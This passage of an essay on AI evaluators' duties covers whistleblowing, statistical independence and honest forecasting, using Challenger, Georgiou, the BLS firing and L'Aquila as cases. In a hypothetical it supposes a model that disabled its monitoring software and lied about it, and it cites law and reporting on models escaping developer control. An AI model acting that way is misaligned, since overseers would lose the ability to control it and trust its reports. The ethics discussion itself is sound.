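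In Boisjoly's experience, contractors had always had to show that it was safe to fly, but that night anyone who thought it was dangerous had to prove it. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager who worked on the O-rings, told NPR forty years later that this was impossible. "Essentially, you have to show that it's going to fail," he said (Michigan Public, 2026).

Suppose the engineers had put the chance of losing the shuttle at 20%. That would have been more than enough to cast doubt on its safety, but far too low to show that the rings would fail. Shifting the burden of proof could therefore reverse the decision even if nobody changed their mind about the rings.

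The engineers might have made a better case with the data they had. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster later compared all the earlier flights. The rings showed heat damage on 3 of the 20 flights with ring temperatures of 66°F or more, and on all 4 of the flights at 63°F or less. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the 4 coldest flights would all be among the 7 with damage was

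(7 × 6 × 5 × 4)/(24 × 23 × 22 × 21),

or about 1 in 300. The statistician Edward Tufte thought that showing all the data would probably have changed the decision. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied that Tufte had misunderstood both their argument and what they knew that night.

Boisjoly had raised his objections with his managers and, through the teleconference, with several NASA officials. He had not told the astronauts, the press or NASA's most senior launch officials, and his NASA contacts did not pass the objections on to those senior officials. After the disaster, he and another Thiokol engineer, Allan McDonald, told the commission what had happened. They drew both praise and condemnation for it, according to GlobalSpec.

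### De George's conditions

Richard De George, an American business ethicist, proposed conditions for deciding when someone like Boisjoly may or must go outside the organisation. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* lists five. De George thought that whistleblowing was permissible when three of them held:

- The organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
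- The employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior and concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
- She has exhausted the other internal procedures, or used as many as the danger to others and her own safety make reasonable.

He thought it became a duty when two more held as well:

- She has evidence, or can get it, that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer that she is right about the threat.
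- She can reasonably expect that a disclosure would avert the harm without costing too much.

The extra conditions limit what an engineer is morally required to do. Whistleblowers often make huge personal sacrifices, and De George did not think anyone had to make them for a warning that nobody would believe or act on.

These conditions permitted Boisjoly to call a newspaper that night, because the harm was serious, he had told his superiors, and he had only a few hours to try anyone else. But he was not obliged to call, because he lacked conclusive data and had little reason to think a reporter could stop the launch. It seems right not to blame him for staying silent. However, the condition about evidence gives managers an undeserved advantage, because they can remove an employee's duty to warn the public about them by withholding data or refusing to pay for tests.

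### Davis's objection

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), the philosopher Michael Davis argued that this standard theory conflicts in three ways with what people know about real whistleblowers. The theory treats whistleblowing as a duty to prevent harm when the personal sacrifice is reasonable, but whistleblowers often lose their jobs, friends and careers. It requires a threat of harm, but many whistleblowers reveal fraud or deceit that may not injure anyone. It also requires a good chance of success, but whistleblowers rarely prevent the harm they reveal. For example, Boisjoly's best-known act of whistleblowing was his testimony to the commission after the astronauts had died.

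Davis proposed that people must speak out to avoid complicity. His theory applies to a person who has learned something through her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily. She must reveal it if she believes, correctly and with good reason, that the organisation is doing serious moral wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks. She doesn't have to expect to stop the wrong, because speaking can end her complicity even if the wrong continues. For Davis, this explains Boisjoly's testimony, because Boisjoly would have helped to deceive the commission if he had let Thiokol give it a misleading account of the launch decision.

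Defenders of the standard theory can answer some of this. De George was saying when people ought to blow the whistle, not predicting what whistleblowers do or how well they succeed. Someone can also have good reason to expect success and then fail. Under Davis's theory, a cleaner who finds a memo about faulty O-rings would have no duty to tell anyone, because she contributed nothing to the launch, and that would be very odd. People probably have both a duty to prevent serious harm when they can and a duty to stop contributing to wrongdoing.

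### An evaluator who has promised confidentiality

Suppose an evaluator is testing a model that a company plans to release in ten days. In 12 of 400 test runs, the model disabled the software monitoring it and then lied about it. The company says her instructions were confusing. She thinks the model has a 5% chance of causing an accident that would kill 10,000 people, and her contract forbids her to discuss the results with outsiders.

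De George asks whether the product "will" do serious harm. It is better to read this condition as covering risks, because taken literally it would exclude a 5% risk, and even the danger to Challenger. Someone then has to decide how large a risk is enough, which depends on how much worse a missed danger would be than a false alarm. Deciding what counts as "serious" also requires value judgments. A model that rejects thousands of disabled job applicants, or that encourages forty teenagers in forty separate conversations to kill themselves, does serious harm by most people's standards. Yet neither would pose a "catastrophic risk" under SB 53, California's main law on advanced AI. The law covers only certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control, and they must risk killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion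 of damage, in a single incident. A State Assembly committee's list of late changes shows that legislators added several exemptions, including one for lawful activity by the federal government. An evaluator who adopts the legal definition also adopts these political choices.

She can satisfy the conditions about internal channels more easily, though not as easily as an employee could. She can tell her own manager and her contact at the company, but she may have no way to reach the company's directors unless her contract gives her one. If the contact promises a fix, she would have to judge whether it was "effective" before she could test it. With ten days left, she doesn't have to wait for the next quarterly board meeting, because De George requires only as many steps as the danger makes reasonable.

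Documented proof is harder to provide. The transcripts probably belong to the company, and copying them might break the law as well as her contract. Outside experts can't repeat her tests because the company has not released the model. Even with the transcripts, a reasonable and impartial observer might side with the company about the confusing instructions. METR found that much of its evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

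How much proof she needs should depend on whom she tells. A public accusation could damage the company badly, so she should have strong evidence before making one. A confidential report to a regulator who can demand the transcripts needs only enough evidence to justify a closer look. De George leaves room for this, since he accepts evidence that a whistleblower can get but doesn't yet have, and the engineers' code also points first to an appropriate authority. (Security researchers have their own answer, which is to publish flaws after a fixed period.)

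The condition about success can give a strange result. If she thinks a warning has a 10% chance of preventing the accident, it will probably fail, so De George would not require it. But on average it would save

0.05 × 0.10 × 10,000 = 50 lives.

It would be better to ask whether the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm, which could also be large. If her disclosure had a 50% chance of ending outside tests that would have saved 80 lives, the expected loss would be 40 lives, and the net expected benefit of speaking would fall to 10. Small changes in these guesses could reverse the answer.

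The engineer also can't judge a warning only by whether it stops the release. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motive for a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety. A resignation that doesn't change the model that prompted it may still affect the rules for later models.

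On De George's conditions, then, she may warn an outsider if she has exhausted the reasonable internal steps, but she probably doesn't have to. Davis's theory is hard to apply, because she is not a member of the company and the company may be making an honest mistake. His reasoning becomes relevant if the company announces that independent evaluators tested the model. Her work would then help to mislead the public, and staying silent would be much harder to defend. (Refusing further work would protect her from contributing again, but it would not correct the announcement.)

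An evaluator can avoid part of this dilemma before she signs a contract. AI evaluators have no established professional code that overrides a contract, but she could ask for a clause that lets her notify a named authority whenever she believes a model endangers life. If she puts the same clause in every contract and applies the same threshold to every client, she can warn the authority without giving up her impartiality.

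### Who the law protects

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to create anonymous channels to their boards, regulators and outside experts, and not to punish anyone who went public after those channels failed.

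SB 53, whose whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026, meets some of their requests. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an AI developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger that results from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent the report. The employee needs only reasonable cause for the belief, a lower standard than De George's convincing evidence. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

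Once an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the law also requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Without this rule, retaliation is very hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

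However, the protection covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not disclosures to the press or the public. The employee must also be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for the narrow eligibility.

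Outside evaluators appear to have no protection under these rules, because they are not the developer's employees. Anyone may report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the law has no explicit provision that lets such a report override an evaluator's contract. Most kinds of incident qualify only after someone has been harmed. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can qualify before anyone is harmed, but not if this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The evaluator with 12 alarming runs would therefore probably have no qualifying incident to report.

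Congress has considered broader protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one has broken a law. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Members of Congress were still arguing over the bill's contents in mid-November (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*), so the amendment had not become law by then.

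Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, might not help most outside evaluators either. It covers independent contractors as well as employees, but defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work. A consultant paid by a developer would qualify, but METR's staff at Anthropic probably would not, at least against Anthropic, because METR pays them. It also isn't clear that the bill's ban on retaliation in a person's terms of work would stop a company from declining to invite an evaluator back.

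Government evaluators are in a better position. Federal law already protects most federal employees who report substantial and specific dangers, presumably including CAISI staff. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would have both this protection and a regulator with the power to block a dangerous model. But the bill was still a draft when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared it with two others on December 4, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

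### Employees' doubts about the strongest models

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report, Mills (2026) spoke in late November 2026 with more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be safely released, and that the models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Several employees also feared executives would put profits before safety.

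OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, so a person who waits for a release date before giving a warning may give it too late.

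Two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and they described similar problems at both companies. But the companies have thousands of employees, the article does not say how many people it means by "many", and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The sources gave readers no test results or transcripts, so the article would not meet De George's standard of evidence. An employee who made the same claims under her own name and released her data would be much more convincing, but SB 53 would not protect her for going to the press. Grassley's bill would not clearly protect her either, which is why AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

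## The statistician's duty to correct misuse

Whistleblowers reveal information that the public doesn't have. An evaluator may also have to deal with someone who claims that her published result proves more than it does. Government statisticians have long dealt with this. By convention they don't say whether a government should cut taxes, but they may object when a minister misuses the unemployment figures.

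### Impartial figures and a right to comment

The UN Statistical Commission adopted its Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics in 1994, and the National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2013) reprints them. Under the first principle, agencies compile useful figures and release them impartially, because citizens are entitled to public information. Under the second and third, they choose their methods on strictly professional grounds and explain them so that people can interpret the figures correctly. Under the fourth, they are "entitled to comment on erroneous interpretation and misuse of statistics."

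A British case shows how narrow a statistician's public correction can be. In 2017 Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, repeated that Britain would take back control of about £350 million a week when it left the European Union. The chair of the UK Statistics Authority, David Norgrove, publicly called this a clear misuse of official statistics because it confused gross payments with net ones. He took no position on whether Britain should leave. Johnson still accused him of distorting what he had written.

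The fourth principle allows agencies to comment on misuse but doesn't require them to. No agency could answer every misreading, but a timid one can use this freedom to stay silent whenever the minister is powerful. The British government has promoted the principle under a stronger name, "Prevention of Misuse", according to Civil Service World's *Covid and the war in Ukraine are tragically graphic illustrations*.

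Statisticians who work for private clients have different obligations. The American Statistical Association's *Ethical Guidelines for Statistical Practice* (2022) require a statistician whose client wants a particular result to oppose attempts to predetermine it and resist pressure to interpret the data selectively. She must disclose how many comparisons she made and the limits on reusing her results, and promptly correct serious errors she discovers after publication. Her employer must accept that a valid study may disappoint whoever commissioned it.

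The guidelines are less definite about other people's errors. A statistician should take "appropriate action" when someone breaks the guidelines, but she should make any accusation of misconduct discreetly, to the relevant institution. She must also protect her client's privileged information. If her client exaggerates her findings in an advertisement, the guidelines do not explicitly instruct her to correct it in public, although she may not use statistics to mislead anyone who relies on them.

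### Andreas Georgiou and the Greek deficit

Andreas Georgiou left the International Monetary Fund in 2010 to run ELSTAT, the new Greek statistical authority, whose predecessor had lost the trust of the rest of Europe. That November ELSTAT put the government's 2009 deficit at 15.4% of GDP (bankingnews.gr, *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα*, 2026), up from the previous official estimate of 13.6%.

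Some people in New Democracy, the party that had governed Greece for most of 2009, thought Andreas Georgiou had inflated the deficit and pushed the country deeper into austerity, according to *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (2025), an opinion article in Kathimerini that defends him. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in 2011 and charged him in 2013. Judges cleared him three times of inflating the figures, most recently in 2019. Courthouse News reported that the European Commission expressed full confidence in ELSTAT's data for his years in charge.

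He was, however, convicted on a second charge, that he had broken his duty by not letting ELSTAT's board vote on the corrected figures. Amstat News (2023), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, recounts that a court acquitted him in 2016, but another court tried him again in 2017 and gave him a suspended two-year sentence. His lawyer compared this to being charged over a fatal car crash and found guilty of not renewing a driving licence. The European code of practice gives the head of a statistical office sole responsibility for such decisions, which makes sense because a board's vote can't change how much the government borrowed last year.

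In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had denied him a fair trial. The Greek Supreme Court later reopened the case and annulled the conviction in September 2026, 15 years after the investigation began (Il Sole 24 Ore, *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni*, 2026).

A third case concerned Georgiou's right to comment publicly on the old statistics. After he did so, the official who had been responsible for them sued him and brought a criminal complaint. Greek courts found him liable for "simple slander", which Amstat News' *ASA, International Community Continue to Decry Georgiou Persecution* explains can apply to true statements if they damage someone's honour. In 2017 a court ordered him to pay €10,000 in damages. The Supreme Court eventually annulled the criminal conviction, but the case might well have discouraged other statisticians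 from speaking out about bad figures.

### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

On August 1, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimated that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and for June from 147,000 to 14,000. Within hours, President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. He claimed without evidence that the report was "rigged" to make him look bad (Camino Gonzalez, 2025, *Trump fires labor data chief over disappointing jobs report*).

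Large revisions are normal for this kind of figure. USAFacts' *Ask an Analyst* explains that the bureau publishes each month's figure three times because some of the employers it surveys reply late. Once a year the bureau also checks its totals against state records. The monthly figure is a small difference between two much larger totals. With about 158 million jobs in the country, an error of 0.1% in the total is 158,000 jobs, more than twice the growth reported for July.

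Trump also accused McEntarfer of faking good figures before the 2024 election to help his opponent, Kamala Harris. But in August 2024, about 11 weeks before the vote, the bureau under McEntarfer had announced that it had probably overcounted jobs by 818,000, which was bad news for Harris. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to run the bureau in 2019, called the dismissal "groundless", according to Fortune (2025).

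Later data made the charge look even weaker. In February 2026 the bureau cut its estimate of job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, according to NACS's *Job Growth Was Overstated in 2025, but 2026 Has Strong Start* (2026). The earlier estimates had been too favorable to the president. They could fairly be criticized as inaccurate, but that doesn't necessarily make them partisan, and the remedy for inaccuracy is a better survey.

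### Why neutral work can look partisan

Georgiou and McEntarfer both published figures that hurt someone powerful. Even a fair-minded observer could become suspicious of an honest agency in this way. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the agency is biased against the government. A biased agency would always publish bad news, while an honest one would publish it half the time. After one bad report, she should put the chance of bias at

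0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5),

or about 18%. After three bad reports in a row, it is about 47%. The agency has done nothing wrong, and she has made no mistake in her reasoning. The economy has simply been bad for three months.

If a statistical agency announces its methods and publication dates in advance, readers can check whether it kept to them when the news was awkward, instead of judging it by the headlines alone. This is a good reason for the UN's rule about explaining methods, and it applies equally to AI evaluators, who may have to report that several models in a row are dangerous.

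Real ties to an interested party make suspicion harder to dispel. Georgiou had worked for the IMF, which was lending Greece money and demanding cuts, so his critics could point to a former employer with a stake in the country's finances. METR's critics point to its staff's friendships with people at AI companies. Such ties justify a closer look at the work. People examined Georgiou's figures for many years, and the figures held up.

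### METR's slowdown result

An evaluator can also gain credibility by publishing results that go against what its staff believe, as METR did in July 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers from large open-source projects and randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to save them time and afterwards thought it had.

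In a note about how it communicates its research, METR said it had worried people would overgeneralise this result and conclude that AI tools were useless. Many of its researchers thought AI was advancing quickly and feared that humanity was unprepared. METR had also recently published evidence that AI systems could complete tasks that take people an hour or two.

METR therefore considered leading with the finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them, which was statistically stronger than the slowdown and seemed more likely to hold in other settings. But to play down the slowdown, METR would have had to assume that its general view of AI was right. If it was overestimating AI, its summary would have misled readers toward its own opinions.

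METR decided to state on its main chart that AI had slowed the developers down, and to fit as much context as it could into the title and subtitle. It could have published only the data and left the conclusions to readers, but it expected that other people would then summarize the results with less knowledge and perhaps less care. It had learned from its earlier paper on the length of tasks that AI can complete, which many readers took to be about all tasks when METR meant only software tasks that a computer could score.

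The context mattered because the slowdown did not last. In February 2026 METR reported on a follow-up experiment begun in August 2025. Developers from the original study now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited developers about 4% faster, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and so avoided the experiment or held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

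Anyone who cited the 2025 result in 2026 as proof that AI slows programmers down was misusing it, even if the original measurement was sound. An evaluator whose subject changes this quickly should put the date and the model's name in the first sentence of any summary, and add a note to the old report when a newer one supersedes it.

### When a company calls a limited test proof of safety

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 300 questions about medicines and finds no dangerous answers. The company then advertises that independent experts have proved its medical advice safe. If the model gave dangerous answers to 1% of such questions, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent tries would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the test can't confidently rule out a failure rate just under 1%. If customers ask a million similar questions a day, nearly 10,000 of the answers could be dangerous.

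Under the American Statistical Association's guidelines, she should have explained these limits before the company could misuse the result. A sentence such as "We cannot rule out a failure rate of 1%" is harder to turn into an advertisement than "We found no failures." Once the advertisement appears, she should write to the company first, because its marketing department may have made an honest mistake. She might give the company three days to correct the advertisement, or less if patients are already relying on the claim.

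If the company refuses, she should correct the claim publicly. The UN principles would give her only a right to do this, but she has something closer to a duty, because the company is using her work to persuade people, few outsiders know enough to spot the error, and readers will take her silence as agreement. She doesn't owe the same effort to every blogger who misquotes her. The duty grows with the size of the error, the number of people who might act on it and how much they rely on her name.

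Her correction should be as narrow as Norgrove's. She can say how many questions she asked, what they covered and what failure rate the result can't exclude. She doesn't need to say that the company lied, which she may not know, or that it should withdraw the product. Her contract must let her make this correction. Georgiou's slander case shows that telling the truth may not protect her, so the contract should also rule out lawsuits over accurate corrections.

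She would also owe the company a correction if she had found one dangerous answer and a campaign group claimed that the model "poisons patients". If she corrected companies that overstated safety but ignored campaigners who overstated danger, her corrections would be partisan as a whole, even if each one was accurate. She could avoid this by keeping a public list of every correction she has requested, with the reply to each.

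### Legal protection

Official statisticians generally have more legal protection than government AI evaluators. European Union law makes the heads of national statistical offices solely responsible for their methods and publications, and forbids dismissing them on grounds that compromise their professional independence. The UK Statistics Authority reports to Parliament and is not part of a minister's department. A 2018 US law requires statistical agencies to produce objective figures and other agencies to respect their independence.

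The AI institutes in Britain and the United States began inside government departments, without laws of their own to protect their independence. Ministers can therefore replace their leaders or change their priorities, and both governments changed the priorities when they renamed the institutes in 2025. The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left that February, soon after Trump took office. Such departures are common in Washington when the government changes and don't prove that anyone pressured her, but her successors have no fixed term to protect them either.

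However, strong laws did not spare Georgiou 15 years of litigation. McEntarfer's post normally came with a four-year term, but the president could still dismiss her (Rugaber, 2025, *Trump fires Bureau of Labor Statistics commissioner after dismal employment report*). The bureau's figures seem to have remained reliable after her dismissal. A year later, Mutikani (2026) reported for Reuters that there was no evidence of manipulation and that the bureau had even announced job losses in some months. Trump withdrew his first choice to replace McEntarfer, the economist E.J. Antoni, after some Republicans objected.

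In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a bureau economist who promised that career staff would approve any changes to its methods. Hours earlier, the bureau had published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing. Established methods and the staff who apply them may protect a figure better than a term of office protects the bureau's head.

Governments can also weaken an agency more slowly. The administration had disbanded the bureau's outside advisory boards before it dismissed McEntarfer, and by the start of 2026 more than a third of the bureau's senior posts were vacant. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* reports that Heidi Shierholz, a former Labor Department economist, thought withholding resources and eroding public trust might do more lasting harm than meddling with the data, which she expected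 whistleblowers to expose.

The administration also plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees, mostly policy staff. Erica Groshen, who ran the bureau from 2013 to 2017, told Mutikani that statisticians should not be among them, because they produce numbers that affect policy but don't hold policy jobs. CAISI's staff would find this harder to argue, because their centre's task of protecting American technology from foreign rules sounds much more like policy.

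Statisticians also have the advantage that people notice when a figure is missing. A 43-day government shutdown kept the BLS from collecting the data for October 2025's unemployment rate, leaving the first gap ever in the series. If a minister quietly told an AI institute to stop testing whether models manipulate voters, there would be no monthly table to show the gap. The institute could make such omissions visible by publishing a list of planned tests each year and later explaining why it had dropped any of them.

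## The forecaster's duty of accuracy

Official statisticians mostly count things that have already happened. An evaluator who gives a model a 5% chance of causing a serious accident is making a forecast, and she may want it to persuade a company to act. Forecasters can be scored by a mathematical rule under which they expect to do best by reporting what they believe, whichever side the forecast helps.

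### Scoring an honest forecast

A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the correct probability, and as strictly proper if every incorrect report does worse. A forecaster has to calculate her expected score from her own beliefs, so her best report under such a rule is the probability she believes to be correct.

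The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is p and reports r has an expected penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

She can't change the last term, because it doesn't contain r. The term before it is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so she does best by reporting p. For an evaluator who believes the risk is 5%, the expected penalties are

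- for reporting 5%: 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475
- for reporting 20%: 0.05 × 0.80² + 0.95 × 0.20² = 0.0700

Exaggerating the danger raises her expected penalty by nearly half. Some rules that look just as sensible would reward her for misreporting her belief. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, her expected penalty would be 0.095 for saying 5% and only 0.05 for saying 0%, so she would do best to deny the danger.

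### Easy questions and rare catastrophes

A scoring rule leaves open which questions to ask. Even a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities expects a penalty of 0.25 on a question as uncertain as a coin toss, but only about 0.01 on an event with a 1% chance, so she can improve her average by choosing easy questions. Forecasting tournaments prevent this by giving everyone the same questions, but the organisers still have to choose them, and if they ask only about the release dates of AI models, the forecasts won't provide much information about who might get hurt.

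The Brier score is also a poor guide to forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. There is a 90% chance that nothing happens for ten years, in which case the second forecaster will have the better score. Even on average, her score is only 0.000081 worse than the first forecaster's. Mistaking a 50% chance for 60% worsens the average score by more than 120 times as much, although a government preparing for catastrophes might care far more about the tenfold error.

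Another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, penalizes a forecaster much more heavily for giving a small probability to an event that then happens, and the penalty is infinite if she called the event impossible. Both rules reward honesty, so choosing between them means deciding which mistakes matter more. Neither helps with a catastrophe that could happen only once, especially if it would kill the people who would score the forecast. An evaluator can build a record by forecasting earlier steps, such as whether a model will pass a particular hacking test by March. That record is some evidence of good judgement, but it doesn't show that her estimate of the catastrophe's probability is right.

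### Too much rain

Audiences and employers punish forecasters by their own standards. For example, weather forecasters tend to predict more rain than falls, which is called "wet bias". In *Accuracy of three major weather forecasting services*, Olson (2014) says this happens because people remember the unpredicted rain that ruined a barbecue but care little when predicted rain doesn't fall.

Suppose a television station multiplies the Brier penalty by k on days when it rains. The forecaster's best report is then

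r = kp/(kp + 1 − p).

If k is 4.3, a meteorologist who believes the chance of rain is 5.5% should say 20%. These figures match a real case. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 14 months of forecasts by an American television network with the weather in 42 places. When the network gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time.

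The forecasts came from the network's website, not its broadcasts. Local television meteorologists seem to be worse, and they came last in Olson's comparison. Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) describes a Kansas City study which found that when local stations forecast a 100% chance of rain, it stayed dry about a third of the time.

However, a forecast can be biased even if nobody had a motive to bias it. Bickel and Kim suspected that the bias came from the network's software. The network's meteorologists changed the description of the weather, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the probability to fit. The program seemed to treat all probabilities below 30% as nearly the same dry forecast. An AI evaluator's estimates might similarly be too high because her tools are crude.

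As with any verdict on risk, caution belongs in deciding how likely an outcome must be before acting on it. A viewer who hates getting wet can choose to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is only 5%, but she needs the forecaster to report that chance accurately.

### Reassurance in L'Aquila

Forecasters can also come under pressure to calm people down. Small tremors had shaken the Italian city of L'Aquila for months when a government commission met there on March 31, 2009. A local technician had been alarming people by predicting earthquakes from radon gas. According to DW, the commission concluded that a large earthquake was "unlikely" but stressed that no instruments could forecast one. But Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, had told a television interviewer shortly before the meeting that there was no danger. Six days later, an earthquake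 killed more than 300 people.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. Many scientists abroad protested that Italy was punishing people for failing to predict an earthquake. According to Science Chronicle (2016), the judge, Marco Billi, denied this. He blamed the defendants for failing to analyse the threat properly and for ignoring a 1995 paper's forecast of a major earthquake there by 2015.

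Billi's reasoning ran to 943 pages. Physics World quotes his finding that the defendants had taken part uncritically in a "media operation" ordered by De Bernardinis's superior, Guido Bertolaso. The central complaint was that the experts had reassured people. Relatives of the dead said that people who would normally have gone outdoors after a strong tremor had stayed inside because the experts seemed to think it was safe.

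The scientists appealed, and their lawyers argued that nobody had proved a clear causal link, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. In November 2014 the appeal court acquitted all six, but it upheld part of the case against De Bernardinis and reduced his sentence to two years. Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals and his conviction a year later (Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015)).

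Suppose the tremors had raised the chance of a large earthquake that week to 1%. A forecaster could accurately have called an earthquake "unlikely", but not said there was "no danger". The Brier score barely differs between forecasts of 1% and 0%, yet a family deciding whether to sleep in the car needed to know about the 1%. The scientists' assessment was cautious, so the acquittals seem right, but the public mostly heard from an official who wanted to keep people calm. Before an evaluator joins a meeting like this, she should ask who will announce the conclusion and insist on publishing her own wording at the same time.

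### Forecasts that change the outcome

The commission's statements could have changed how many people were indoors, but not the earthquake itself. Forecasts about human behaviour, however, can change the event they predict. They may be self-fulfilling, as when drivers warned of a petrol shortage rush to fill their tanks, or self-defeating, as when engineers repair a dam they were warned would burst.

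Proper scoring rules assume that forecasts don't influence the outcomes they predict. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after she has made it. They show that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point.

Suppose a respected analyst forecasts whether a bank will fail. If she says 0%, depositors stay calm and the real chance of failure is 20%. If she says 100%, many withdraw their money and the chance is 80%. In between, the chance rises evenly with her forecast, so 50% is the only accurate forecast. But her expected Brier penalty is 0.25 if she says 50% and 0.20 if she says either 0% or 100%. She scores best by claiming a certainty she doesn't have, and she scores equally well whether her forecast helps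 save the bank or ruin it.

Oesterheld and colleagues found a partial remedy for yes-or-no questions. If the forecast has only a limited influence, one can design scoring rules whose best report is as close to a fixed point as desired. This is impossible for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Suppose a company will repair its model if an evaluator puts the chance of an accident at 10% or more. The chance is 30% without the repair and 1% with it. Any single number she publishes will be wrong, because a forecast of 10% or more lowers the chance to 1% and a lower forecast leaves it at 30%.

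She can avoid this with a conditional forecast, which gives both figures and the action each depends on. A scoring rule can then account for both what the company did and what happened next. However, if the company makes the repair, nobody will learn whether the 30% was right. She also expects a penalty of about 0.01 if it makes the repair and 0.21 if it doesn't, so she could improve her score by exaggerating the danger of doing nothing.

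### How close to stand to the decision

Intelligence analysts have argued since 1949 about how closely a forecaster should work with the people who will act on her forecasts. That year Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who had done intelligence research during World War II, published *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*. He wanted analysts to inform policy but not help make it. If officials asked, analysts could compare the possible courses of action, but "without indicating choice".

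In *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, Jack Davis traces this doctrine partly to Kent's experience at the State Department, which had broken up his research unit and put its analysts under the officials who made policy. Kent thought analysts in that position would inevitably slant their work to suit their bosses, but he thought being too far from policy was the greater danger. His compromise was to keep analysts in a separate organisation and have them constantly ask officials what they needed to know.

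Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly worked in intelligence, attacked the book in a review. He complained that intelligence officers treated the future as "a tape all printed up inside a machine" and saw their job as reading it out. He thought it was a mistake to predict that General de Gaulle would take power in France in six months. To make a useful prediction, analysts would have to name the factors that would decide whether he did and explain how outsiders could influence them. Kendall also objected that analysts who had to leave American policy out of their research could never say what would happen if that policy changed.

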